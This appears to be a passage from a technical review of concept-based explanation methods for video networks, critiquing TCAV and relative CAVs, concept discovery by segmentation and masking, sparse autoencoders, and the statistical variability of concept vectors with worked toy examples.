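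To check whether the results were due to chance, they repeated the procedure with 10 other random sets and applied a two-sided t-test with a Bonferroni correction. The moving concepts passed at p < 0.05, but CAVs that separated random clips from other random clips did not.

Ten runs are enough to confirm a large, consistent effect. With a corrected threshold of 0.025, the average score has to be about 0.85 standard deviations from 0.5 to pass, compared with about 0.1 for the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically used. So if a set doesn't pass with ten runs, that is only weak evidence that it has no effect. As in the original test, the repeats couldn't reveal an accidental pattern in the concept examples. The paper's hypothesis tests cover only the moving concepts.

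### Two scores that must add up to one

Directly comparing frozen and moving clips gave the most dramatic result, but relative CAVs can produce such a result from a tiny difference.

Suppose a linear classifier separates moving clips from frozen ones, and its weight vector $w$ points towards the moving clips. As with the relative CAVs for stripes and dots, the CAV for frozen clips points the opposite way, so it is $-w$. For a tennis video with gradient $g$, the two sensitivities are

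$$S_{\text{moving}} = g \cdot w, \qquad S_{\text{frozen}} = g \cdot (-w) = -S_{\text{moving}}$$

Unless the sensitivity is exactly zero, each video counts towards one concept and not the other. If $n_+$ of the $n$ videos have a positive sensitivity to "moving", $n_-$ a negative one and $n_0$ a sensitivity of zero, then

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{moving}} + \text{TCAV}_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{n_+}{n} + \frac{n_-}{n} = 1 - \frac{n_0}{n}$$

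The sample code for Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, includes this step. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* describes an example classifier that learns one set of weights for two concepts, and the code then negates those weights to make a second set. The sample scores include 0.58 and 0.42. In the library's zebra tutorial, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, stripes and random images score 1 and 0 in one comparison and 0.98 and 0.02 in another.

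A toy layer with two activations shows how misleading such a pair can be. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for random clips, (3, 0) for clips of frozen rackets and (3, 1) for clips of moving rackets. Each CAV points from the average of its negative examples to the average of its positive examples and is scaled to length 1. The table gives the sensitivities for three possible gradients of the tennis logit.

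| Gradient | Frozen against random | Moving against random | Moving against frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| (1, −0.2) | 1.00 | 0.89 | −0.2 |
| (−1, 0.2) | −1.00 | −0.89 | 0.2 |

If all 30 tennis videos had the gradient (1, 0.2), the relative scores would be 1 for the moving racket and 0 for the frozen one, even though the frozen racket would raise the tennis logit almost exactly as much as the moving one when each is measured against random clips. If the gradient were (−1, 0.2), the relative scores would still be 1 and 0, although both rackets would lower the logit.

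Saha and colleagues describe their direct comparison as between the spatial (frozen) and spatiotemporal (moving) versions of a specific concept and mention no other concept, so it probably includes only those two. If so, the frozen version's low score follows automatically from the moving version's high one and isn't a separate finding. The result would then be compatible with a network that relies heavily on the racket's appearance and gets a little extra from its motion, although they write that the last layer "exclusively prefers" the moving version.

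Adding random clips as a third concept can change the result. In the toy layer, the classifier for frozen rackets would then compare (3, 0) with the average of moving and random clips, (1.5, 0.5), which gives a direction of (1.5, −0.5). With the gradient (1, 0.2), the sensitivity before scaling is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The frozen racket's score rises from 0 to 1, although the network, the racket clips and the tennis videos are unchanged. A report of a relative score therefore needs to list every concept compared.

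The choice of layer can also push scores towards 0 or 1. In many video networks, the final activations pass only through an average over positions and a linear layer before they become logits. The gradient is then the same for every video, so all 30 sensitivities along a CAV are equal and the score has to be 0 or 1, however small the sensitivity is. If the last layer that Saha and colleagues tested is close to this point, a nearly all-or-nothing result there is unsurprising.

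Complementary scores cause trouble in significance tests too. Captum's tutorial applies a t-test for two independent samples to the scores for stripes and the scores for random images, even though each pair comes from the same run and adds up to 1. If the stripes scores have an average of $\bar{T}$ and a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ runs, the random scores have an average of $1 - \bar{T}$ and the same standard deviation, so

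$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - (1 - \bar{T})}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = \sqrt{2}\ \cdot\ \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

This is about 1.4 times the value from testing the same scores against 0.5, although the second column adds no data. Suppose ten runs average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The test against 0.5 gives $t$ = 2.1 and $p$ ≈ 0.06, while the independent-samples test gives $t$ = 3.0 and $p$ ≈ 0.008. Saha and colleagues say they followed Kim's procedure and don't name their software, so their p-values may not have this problem.

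### What else differs between the clips

Even if the network strongly favours the moving clips over the frozen ones, motion may not be the reason.

The frozen clips are unlike nearly everything in the training data, because in most YouTube footage something moves, even if it's only the camera. A classifier that separates moving crops from frozen ones could therefore learn the difference between ordinary video and a still picture. A step towards ordinary video might raise the tennis logit, but it might also raise the logits for dining or dancing.

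Moving clips also contain more information about appearance. A clip of a swinging racket shows the racket's face, its edge and the blur of a fast stroke, while a frozen clip shows a single view. A network that ignored the order of the frames would still get more evidence of tennis from the moving clip.

The padding also differs between the two sets. The border grows and shrinks in a moving clip as the box changes size, but stays constant in a frozen clip, which repeats one crop. With only 25 to 30 clips per concept, a linear classifier could easily separate the two sets by their borders.

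The crops may also hide some of the motion that matters. Each crop follows the racket and sits in the centre of the frame, so the racket no longer travels across the picture. It still turns and changes shape while the court slides past behind it. If the network recognises a stroke by the racket's path across the frame, the moving concept's score could be too low because these clips contain little of that path.

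Finally, a racket takes up much of the frame in its concept clip but only a small part of it in an ordinary tennis video, often away from the centre. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) says that CAVs can depend on position. A CAV that mostly reflects the middle of the frame may be a poor guide to how the network processes a racket near the edge.

### How much a relative CAV can separate

Saha and colleagues write that relative scores help separate the effects of correlated concepts, and they refer to Kim for the details. Kim and colleagues made a more cautious claim. They observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular, and they proposed relative CAVs to distinguish such concepts more finely.

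A relative CAV removes much of what the two sets share. Frozen and moving rackets both come from tennis videos, so if the same court colours appear behind both, they do little to help the classifier separate the sets. But the relative CAV keeps any feature that is more common in one set than the other. Suppose a third activation in the toy layer responds to padding, so that frozen rackets average (3, 0, 0) and moving ones (3, 1, 2). The relative direction is (0, 1, 2), or about (0, 0.45, 0.89) at unit length. For a tennis logit with the gradient (1, 0, 0.1), the sensitivity is 0.089. This is positive for every such video, so the moving racket scores 1, although the logit doesn't depend on the motion activation.

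Overlapping concepts are another problem. A crop of someone playing tennis usually includes their racket, so a racket classifier that uses people as negative examples has some rackets among both the positives and the negatives. It may learn the difference between a large racket and a small one instead. Relative CAVs are useful for closely matched concepts, but the tester has to do the matching.

### Better comparisons for a moving racket

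Saha and colleagues could narrow down the possible explanations for a high score by replacing the frozen clips with the following negative examples, which are more like the moving clips.

| Negative examples | Differences removed | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen crops with the moving clip's changing border | Padding | Motion, number of views, unnatural stillness |
| The moving clip's frames in shuffled order | Padding, number of views, stillness | Frame order and smoothness |
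| The moving clip's frames in reverse | Padding, number of views, stillness, most of the smoothness | Direction of time |

If the moving racket still scored higher than the shuffled version, the padding and the extra views couldn't explain its score. However, shuffled video is jerky and just as unlike the training data as frozen video, so the network might respond to the jerkiness. Reversed video avoids most of this problem, but tennis is a poor class for a reversal test. A stroke played backwards still looks much like tennis, so a network hardly needs to distinguish the two to recognize the sport. Saha and colleagues mention a better pair, picking up an object and putting it down.

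Testing more classes would help check the suspicion that the CAV represents video in general. The tester could compute the score of the moving-against-frozen racket CAV for dining videos. If that score is also close to 1, the direction has little to do with tennis. The tester could also train a CAV on moving and frozen dining clips and apply it to the tennis class. A high score would suggest that almost any movement raises the tennis logit.

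Another useful check would be to freeze the 30 tennis videos themselves or shuffle their frames, then measure how far the tennis logit falls. This would show how much the prediction depends on changes between frames without relying on a CAV, though it wouldn't identify the racket as the source of the motion. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* instead uses a test designed to rule out features that respond only to the content of the current frame.

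### Later uses

Saha and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that experiments on other video networks would strengthen them. They also warn that adversarial attacks can raise or lower a concept's TCAV score. They suggest trying a text-to-video model to make concept clips. A tester could then request clips of the same racket and court with and without a swing, but would have to check that the clips differ only in the swing.

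Nobody appears to have repeated the tennis experiment on another class or network. *PCBEAR* (2025), which builds an action recognition model on human poses, cites the paper, as do two more recent works on video explanations, *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) and *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026). Lee and colleagues criticise concept methods for analysing finished video models in general, because these methods don't sort concepts into types such as motion, objects and scenes. Video-TCAV does label its clips as static or moving, but the labels are based on how the tester made the clips, and the CAV may have picked up something else.

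*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies TCAV to a different kind of video model, one that predicts how learners interact with teaching videos. It trains a CAV for each concept and another for a random concept, then counts the positively predicted examples for which the model is more sensitive to the real concept than to the random one. This scoring rule would suit the comparison between frozen and moving rackets, though the paper doesn't test the tennis result. If each version had its own CAV and was compared with a random concept, both could score close to 1, which a direct comparison between the two can't show.

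## Space-time segments: concepts discovered from the videos themselves

Saha and colleagues could test only the rackets, balls and players that they had cut out of tennis videos. Ji and colleagues instead used an algorithm to find concepts in a class's videos. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) also use an algorithm to find concepts, but inside video transformers, and they measure a concept's importance by deleting it instead of taking a derivative.

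### From 200 videos to 25 concepts

Ji and colleagues trained their three convolutional networks on ten randomly chosen classes from Kinetics-700, a larger version of Kinetics-400, with 6,846 videos for training and 480 for testing. They then handled each class separately.

1. Take 200 training videos and cut each into supervoxels, connected regions that extend over several frames, such as a swinging arm. Do this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to catch both large and small things.
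2. Discard near-duplicates. If two pieces of 100 units each share 70, the shared part is 70/130 = 0.54 of their combined volume. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so one of them goes.
3. Enlarge each piece to the network's input size, fill the empty area with grey and record the activations near the output.
4. Group the pieces into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, and keep the 40 pieces closest to each cluster's centre.
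5. Train a CAV on the 40 pieces, with the same number of random videos from another dataset, HMDB, as negative examples.
6. Compute the TCAV score of each cluster for its class.

In the C3D network, the two highest-scoring clusters for the class "bending back" (0.94 and 0.89) showed body parts and the bending movement. The two lowest-scoring clusters (0.25 and 0.26) showed mostly background.

The negative examples are a weak point because they are HMDB videos, which lack the grey surroundings of the pieces. A classifier can therefore separate the two by the grey alone. All 25 CAVs of a class may share a component for the grey, which would push their scores in the same direction.

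The choice of layer can also force a single CAV's score to 0 or 1, as it may have done in the tennis test. For R3D-18 and I3D, Ji and colleagues used the activations after global average pooling, and in the standard versions of these networks only a linear layer follows. A score between 0 and 1 could then come only from averaging over several CAVs (they prepared 50 groups of random videos). That average would measure how often the sign stays the same when the random videos change, rather than how many videos the concept helps.

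### Adding and removing pieces

To check the scores, Ji and colleagues edited the test videos. They cut each video into pieces and assigned each piece to the nearest cluster. Then they either added the pieces to a blank video, one concept at a time, or removed them from the full video in the same way. The table gives the accuracy in percent after they had added or removed five concepts.

| Network | Full video | Five added: highest / random / lowest scores | Five removed: highest / random / lowest scores |
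|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 79.6 | 58.5 / 55.8 / 52.3 | 43.5 / 45.0 / 47.7 |
| R3D-18 | 75.6 | 46.7 / 41.3 / 41.5 | 24.4 / 28.1 / 28.1 |
| I3D | 85.6 | 61.9 / 56.7 / 55.8 | 41.9 / 44.0 / 46.3 |

The high-scoring concepts matter more than random ones in every row, but not by much. R3D-18 keeps only about 30% of its original accuracy after losing its top five concepts, a result Ji and colleagues stress, and 37% after losing five random ones. Most of the fall comes from cutting large holes in the video. Removing the top concepts instead of random ones lowers accuracy by a further 3.75 points, or 18 of the 480 videos.

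When fewer concepts are added or removed, random ones sometimes affect accuracy more than the highest-scoring ones. I3D's accuracy was 23.3% with only the highest-scoring concept and 25.8% with only a random one. R3D-18's accuracy was 66.3% without its top two concepts and 64.4% without two random ones.

The gaps were wider on KTH, an older dataset of low-resolution videos showing six actions, such as boxing and jogging. With larger pieces and 15 clusters per class, C3D reached 66.6% accuracy when the three highest-scoring concepts were added, 59.7% with three random concepts and 48.4% with the three lowest-scoring ones. But KTH videos have large blank backgrounds, so a ranking that only puts the person ahead of the background would do well.

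The paper doesn't report how much of the picture each group of concepts covers. If high-scoring clusters tend to contain larger pieces, adding them would raise accuracy partly because it reveals more of the video.

### Concepts inside attention heads

Kowal and colleagues segment the network's activations instead of the video's pixels, because a network doesn't necessarily divide a video by colour. A later layer may process a hand and the cup it holds as one thing, even though they differ in colour.

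A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The method works on one head at a time. For each of 30 videos, it divides the head's keys into about 12 connected segments of similar keys, which extend over space and time. It then averages the keys within each segment, which leaves about 360 vectors per head.

To group these vectors, they use convex non-negative matrix factorization. With the segments as the columns of a matrix $T$, the method looks for non-negative matrices $G$ and $C$ that minimise

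$$\lVert T - TGC \rVert^2$$

Each column of $TG$ is a weighted average of real segments and is the centre of one concept. $C$ contains the weights for rebuilding every segment as a mixture of those centres. Kowal and colleagues repeat this for every head in every layer, so each concept belongs to a particular head. The segments have to be compact, which makes it hard to find concepts that spread over the whole picture, such as camera movement.

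### Masking many concepts at once

One way to measure a concept's importance is to set the head's activations to zero wherever the concept's segments lie and see how much worse the network performs. This works for convolutional networks, but Kowal and colleagues found that masking a single concept in a transformer has little effect, because other heads carry much of the same information.

Their solution is to mask a large share of all concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and to repeat this with thousands of random selections. If $\tilde{y}$ is the network's normal output, $\hat{y}_k$ its output under the $k$-th mask, $y$ the right answer and $D$ a measure of performance, the importance of concept $c_i$ is

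$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(D(\tilde{y}, y) - D(\hat{y}_k, y)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \in C^k]$$

The bracket is the performance lost under mask $k$. The last factor is 1 if the mask covers the concept and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network has four concepts and recognises tennis as long as it has either the racket or the ball. The crowd and the sky make no difference. Masking any one concept costs nothing, so all four would look unimportant. Now mask three at a time:

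| Masked | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| racket, ball, crowd | 1 |
| racket, ball, sky | 1 |
| racket, crowd, sky | 0 |
| ball, crowd, sky | 0 |

The racket appears in the first three masks, which cause a total loss of 2, so its importance is 2/4 = 0.5. The ball also gets 0.5. The network doesn't use the crowd or the sky, but each gets 0.25 because it shares one mask with both the racket and the ball. The order of the concepts is right, but a positive value alone doesn't show that a concept matters.

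The share of concepts that each mask covers affects how often redundant concepts are all masked together. If ten concepts carry the same information and each mask covers a random half of all concepts, all ten are masked in about one mask in 1,024. This would happen about four times in the 4,000 masks that Kowal and colleagues used for most models. If each mask covered 80% of the concepts, it would happen in about one mask in nine.

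They tested the ranking on VideoMAE, a video transformer trained to classify the actions in Something-Something v2, by removing concepts in order of importance and measuring accuracy on ten random classes. Their ranking separated important from unimportant concepts far better than masking one concept at a time. A gradient-based ranking also did much worse on VideoMAE, but it did about as well on TCOW, a model that tracks an object even when it is hidden. The test removes concepts by masking them, so it favours rankings based on masking over those based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

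### A third of the heads, and six ways to spill

The same calculation can rank whole heads, and Kowal and colleagues used it to prune VideoMAE. According to the paper's introduction, this raised accuracy by 4.3% and cut computation by 33%. The result covers only six of the 174 classes in Something-Something v2, all involving spills, such as "Spilling something onto something" and "Pouring something into something until it overflows".

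| VideoMAE on the six spill classes | Accuracy | Computation per clip (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| A third of the heads removed | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| Half of the heads removed | 37.8% | 91.1 |

The gain is 4.3 percentage points over the unpruned model. Kowal and colleagues ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on validation videos, so they didn't use the test videos to choose which heads to remove. But they don't report accuracy on the other 168 classes. Removing heads that support rival classes makes the network more likely to predict "spilling", which improves accuracy on videos of spills but could reduce it on other videos. They also don't report the accuracy after removing a random third of the heads.

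The reduction in computation is also puzzling. It is almost exactly proportional to the number of heads removed, but a transformer does much of its arithmetic outside the heads. The paper doesn't explain how the computation was counted.

### What four models have in common

Kowal and colleagues also looked for concepts that several models share. They compared TCOW, the VideoMAE classifier, a version of VideoMAE trained without labels, and InternVideo, which learned to match videos with text. Concepts from different models count as similar if they cover the same parts of the same videos. Their similarity is the volume they all cover divided by the volume that at least one covers.

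In videos of rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something, the researchers found 40 sets of four matching concepts, one from each model. The average overlap was 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets of four. This comparison exaggerates the result because the researchers kept only sets with more than 15% overlap, which guaranteed an average above 15%. A better comparison would count how many sets pass the threshold when the concepts are deliberately paired with the wrong videos.

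On visual inspection, the shared concepts included regions fixed in space and time in the early layers and concepts that tracked objects in the middle layers. All the models except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic scenes, also had concepts that tracked hands. In the deep layers, three models had a concept for a container before something dropped into it. One of the three was the VideoMAE model trained without labels, so such a concept can form without action labels.

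Work on still images suggests that a list of discovered concepts may depend partly on the method used to find them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on three image models together and a separate one on each model. Only 23 to 38% of the joint concepts closely matched one from the separate runs. Concepts active in all three models at once matched more often and tended to contribute most to rebuilding the models' activations.

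### A small step or a missing piece

A derivative along a CAV leaves the clip intact and measures how the model's output changes when the activations shift slightly in one direction. Masking deletes everything that a head carries in one region. The two methods can give completely different results when concepts occur together.

For one clip, a toy network has an activation of 3 for the racket and 2 for the ball. The table compares two rules for the tennis logit, both of which give 2 here.

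| Rule for the logit | Derivative for racket, ball | Loss if the racket is masked | Loss if the ball is masked | Loss if both are masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: the smaller of (racket + ball) and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both are needed: the smaller of racket and ball | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the derivative misses both concepts, and so does masking them one at a time, because either concept is enough. Only masking both together reveals that the network needs one of them. Under the second rule, the derivative gives all the credit to the ball, because the weaker concept limits the logit. Masking one at a time attributes the full loss to each concept, so the single losses add up to twice the joint loss. Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, give the same warning about a video model that they explain by masking one named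 concept at a time.

Random masking would give the racket and the ball equal credit under the first rule. That is reasonable for ranking, but the scores don't show whether the network needs both objects or can rely on either one alone. Finding out requires masking the pair together and each object separately.

Correlated examples can also leave a CAV entangled, so that the ball's CAV captures some of the racket's influence. Masking has a similar problem when objects overlap in the picture, because masking a segment that contains both the hand and the racket removes both, regardless of how the segment is labeled.

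### Sparse autoencoders and flickering features

Both methods so far start from connected regions. Sparse autoencoders look for directions instead, and Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to two networks, VideoMAE and the image model DINOv2. For each small patch of the video, the network produces 768 activations. The autoencoder turns them into 6,144 numbers, called features, keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

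$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its learned direction and $b$ is a constant. Each $d_j$ could take the place of a CAV in the concept test.

Keeping exactly 64 features can make them unstable across video frames. Suppose a feature for a pushing hand ranks 64th in one frame with a strength of 0.50, just ahead of another at 0.49. A slight change in the next frame can swap their ranks, and the hand feature then drops to zero although the hand is still there. Dokme and Vishwanath found that the correlation between neighbouring frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's own activations but 0.277 for the autoencoder's features.

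They reduced the flicker by adding a training penalty that encourages each patch to keep the same features from one frame to the next. Combined with splitting the features into a general and a detailed group, this could raise the correlation to 0.462. But the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.454 to 0.281, so the steadier features describe less of what the network computes. The penalty may also work against features for brief events, such as the moment when a hand lets go, which should switch on and off quickly. It also assumes a fairly still camera, and it helped less on Kinetics-400, where the camera moves more.

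To test whether the features matter, Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the actions in Something-Something v2. When they used the steadier features, deleting the ten with the largest weights reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while deleting ten random ones did not reduce it. This shows which features the new classifier uses, but DINOv2 has no action classifier of its own, so the experiment can't show that a video model uses those features to recognise actions.

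In a control experiment, the directions $d_j$ were frozen at random values and only the part that computes the features was trained. The classifier reached 19.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 19.7% it reached with learned directions. Good classification is therefore no evidence that the learned directions represent anything, although they reconstructed the activations much better than the random ones.

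*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders to remove unwanted content from text-to-video generators. It replaces the patch-by-patch design with one that keeps neighbouring positions together. Li and colleagues instead use a motion test to select autoencoder features and then erase them, with mixed results.

### A cluster without a name

None of these methods names the concepts it finds, so a person has to. If all 40 pieces in a cluster that Ji and colleagues call "hand" come from videos of people cooking sausages, the concept could equally be "hand with tongs", "skin colour" or "something moving above a pan". The TCAV score would be the same under each name, but the explanation would be very different.

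For a few concepts, Kowal and colleagues could check the label against the objects' known positions. In TCOW, the best-matching concept for containers overlapped the true containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for the model's final output. The best match for the tracked object reached only 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the output. Overlap can show that a concept lies in the right place, but not whether it responds to containers or, for example, to any large object that stays still.

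The autoencoder features are harder to name. For each feature, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated it most strongly and counted how many shared the most common action. Across 50 leading features, this count averaged 1.36 with the ordinary autoencoder and 1.74 with the best alternative, where the lowest possible count is one. So very few features would suit the name of an action, though one that they illustrate fits "pushing something off the table". A feature can still stand for an object or a surface that appears in many actions.

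They also found a fault in a popular measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. The measure checks how similar the feature's top clips are, but the score depends on which model is used to compare them. When the clips were compared using each network's own activations, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When they were compared using CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, both scored about 0.68.

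Software can suggest names for concepts. *TIDE* (2025) mentions earlier work that uses CLIP's text encoder to name autoencoder features. In *Concepts in Motion* (2025), every concept starts as text, because a vision-language model proposes objects and actions from the training videos. Automatic naming saves labour, but the match between the words and the activations still needs to be tested.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built such a test for still images. They first match features to labels people gave the images. One label may need several features, since "striped belly" can split into features for stripes and for bellies. Because a feature can match a label by responding to a typical background, they then use pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the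 same bird with a striped one. The matched features should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the pairs, so a closer match to a label did not make that label a more reliable name for the features.

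## Running the same test again: how classifiers and scores vary

Two testers can get different TCAV scores for the same network, class and concept images if they compute the CAV with different methods or draw different random images as negative examples. Drawing more images reduces only the disagreement due to chance, so the choice of method matters however much data there is.

### Five ways to compute a CAV

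Most testers follow Kim and colleagues and take the CAV from a linear classifier. Let $a_i$ be the activations of example $i$, and let $t_i$ be +1 for a concept example and −1 for a random one. With weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the margin $m_i = t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)$ is positive when the classifier sorts the example correctly. Three common classifiers minimise these quantities:

$$\text{support vector machine:}\quad \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - m_i)$$

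$$\text{logistic regression:}\quad \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right)$$

$$\text{ridge regression:}\quad \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i (1 - m_i)^2$$

The first term penalises large weights, and the tester sets its strength $\lambda$. The rest is a loss for each example. The three losses differ in how they treat easy examples.

| Margin | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Ridge regression |
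|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong side) | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (far on the right side) | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

Only the harder examples, those with a margin of 1 or less, shape a support vector machine's CAV, whereas ridge regression also penalises an example for being too far on the correct side.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label, by choosing vectors $h$ and $c$ that minimise

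$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - c \rVert^2$$

The best fit passes through the average of each group, so $c + h$ is the concept average $\bar a_C$ and $c - h$ is the random average $\bar a_R$. Therefore $h = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar a_C - \bar a_R)$, half the difference between the two averages. This direction is called the pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV, and it has no $\lambda$ to tune.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, draw the vector from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples. With $n_C$ concept examples and $n_R$ random ones, this is

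$$\bar a_C - \frac{n_C \bar a_C + n_R \bar a_R}{n_C + n_R} = \frac{n_R}{n_C + n_R}\,(\bar a_C - \bar a_R)$$

The fraction is positive, so FastCAV and PatternCAV are identical once scaled to length 1. Findings about one therefore apply to the other.

### Same clips, opposite signs

Suppose a toy layer has two activations. The first is the concept (1 if present, 0 if not) plus noise, and the second is the same noise.

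| Clip | Noise | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 3 | (4, 3) |
| With the concept | −3 | (−2, −3) |
| Without the concept | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Without the concept | −3 | (−3, −3) |

No threshold on the first activation separates the two groups. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise and leaves 1 or 0, so a classifier that is free to separate the groups perfectly learns the direction (1, −1). The group means are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the pattern direction is (1, 0).

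If the class logit has the gradient (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1 along the classifier direction and 1 along the pattern direction. (Scaling the classifier direction to length 1 changes −1 to −0.71 but keeps the sign negative.) If every clip of the class has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0 with the classifier direction and 1 with the pattern direction.

Here the pattern direction gives the right answer. Adding the concept to a clip raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the noise unchanged, so the logit rises by 1. The classifier's weight of −1 on the second activation helps detect the concept, but the concept doesn't lower that activation. Pahde and colleagues took this distinction from brain imaging research, where people had been misreading classifier weights in the same way.

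The penalty strength alone can also change the sign of the sensitivity, and so whether a concept appears to help or hurt a class. For these four clips, ridge regression gives a direction proportional to $(36 + \lambda, -36)$. With no penalty, this direction is (1, −1), and with a very large one it approaches (1, 0). The sensitivity for the gradient (1, 2) is proportional to $\lambda - 36$, so it is negative for $\lambda$ below 36 and positive above.

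The difference of means relies on the noise averaging out. Suppose the second activation responds to a tennis court and averages 1 higher in the concept clips. The difference of means then becomes (2, 1) and the sensitivity becomes 4, although adding the concept alone would still raise the logit by only 1. PatternCAV therefore handles variation that is unrelated to the concept, but its direction also includes any correlated concept.

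### When the true direction is known

Pahde and colleagues compared the methods on images where they could add or remove the concept. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, each defined by a single body part. For each image, they took the difference between its activations with and without the concept as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's CAV, but the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

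The comparison favors PatternCAV because the true direction is itself a difference in activations. But that direction is a reasonable target for a sensitivity test, which is supposed to measure what happens when a concept becomes stronger.

A network has to use the defining body part to recognise these birds, so the TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible with PatternCAV and closer to it with the classifiers. In ResNet18, they were as far as possible with every method. Scores of 0 and 1 count as equally good on this measure, though, so it can't detect a CAV with the wrong sign.

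Pahde and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by retraining the networks with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV, then measuring how much of a heatmap still fell on the timestamp. In VGG16, the share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with PatternCAV but only to 0.55 with the support vector machine. In ResNet18, it hardly changed with any method. They still consider a classifier the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

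Schmalwasser and colleagues mainly wanted a faster method. Theirs was on average 46 times faster than a support vector machine, which matters for layers with up to a million activations. They show that the two methods give matching directions if the activations in both groups follow normal distributions that spread equally in every direction, and if nearly all examples influence the support vector machine. The second condition tends to hold when there are far more activations than examples. The toy layer doesn't meet the condition about spread, because its noise moves both activations together.

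Both methods finished in seven of the eight image networks tested, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. In those seven, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. The CAVs are therefore related but far from interchangeable for a photograph whose sensitivity is close to zero. Where the two methods' TCAV scores were compared, they still led to similar conclusions. For example, both methods ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags for the class "ladybug" in the later layers of GoogleNet.

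FastCAV also changed less when the random images changed. The average similarity between repeated CAVs was 0.60 to 0.83, against 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machine. This is partly because the concept images stay the same, which fixes one end of the FastCAV vector, while the support vector machine is retrained each time using a randomised procedure. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, about twice as many as Saha and colleagues had for each tennis concept.

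### Ten times the random examples

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives a theory of how CAVs vary from one random draw to the next. It keeps the concept examples fixed and lets the number $N$ of random examples grow, because random images are cheap and labelled concepts are not. Its main theorem, for logistic regression with a penalty, rests on four assumptions:

- the random examples lie on all sides of the concept examples' average, whichever direction one looks in;
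- extreme activations are sufficiently rare;
- the classifier's intercept falls at a predictable rate as random examples come to outnumber concept examples;
- the CAV settles on a fixed vector as $N$ grows.

Since the last assumption already grants that the CAV settles, the theorem's contribution is the speed. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random examples and $\beta_\infty$ the vector it settles on, then

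$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

so for large $N$ the errors follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Adding up the variances of all the CAV's entries gives a total that falls in proportion to $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The paper proves similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means.

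The experiments used between 10 and 300 random examples and computed 50 CAVs at each setting, then repeated this ten times. They covered image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census records, language models for film reviews, and models that combine images with text. The variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in every case. For a given amount of computing time, the difference of means varied least.

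More random examples can't make up for a small concept set, however. According to *α-TCAV*, the variance of the difference of means has one term for each group:

$$\frac{V_C}{n_C} + \frac{V_R}{n_R}$$

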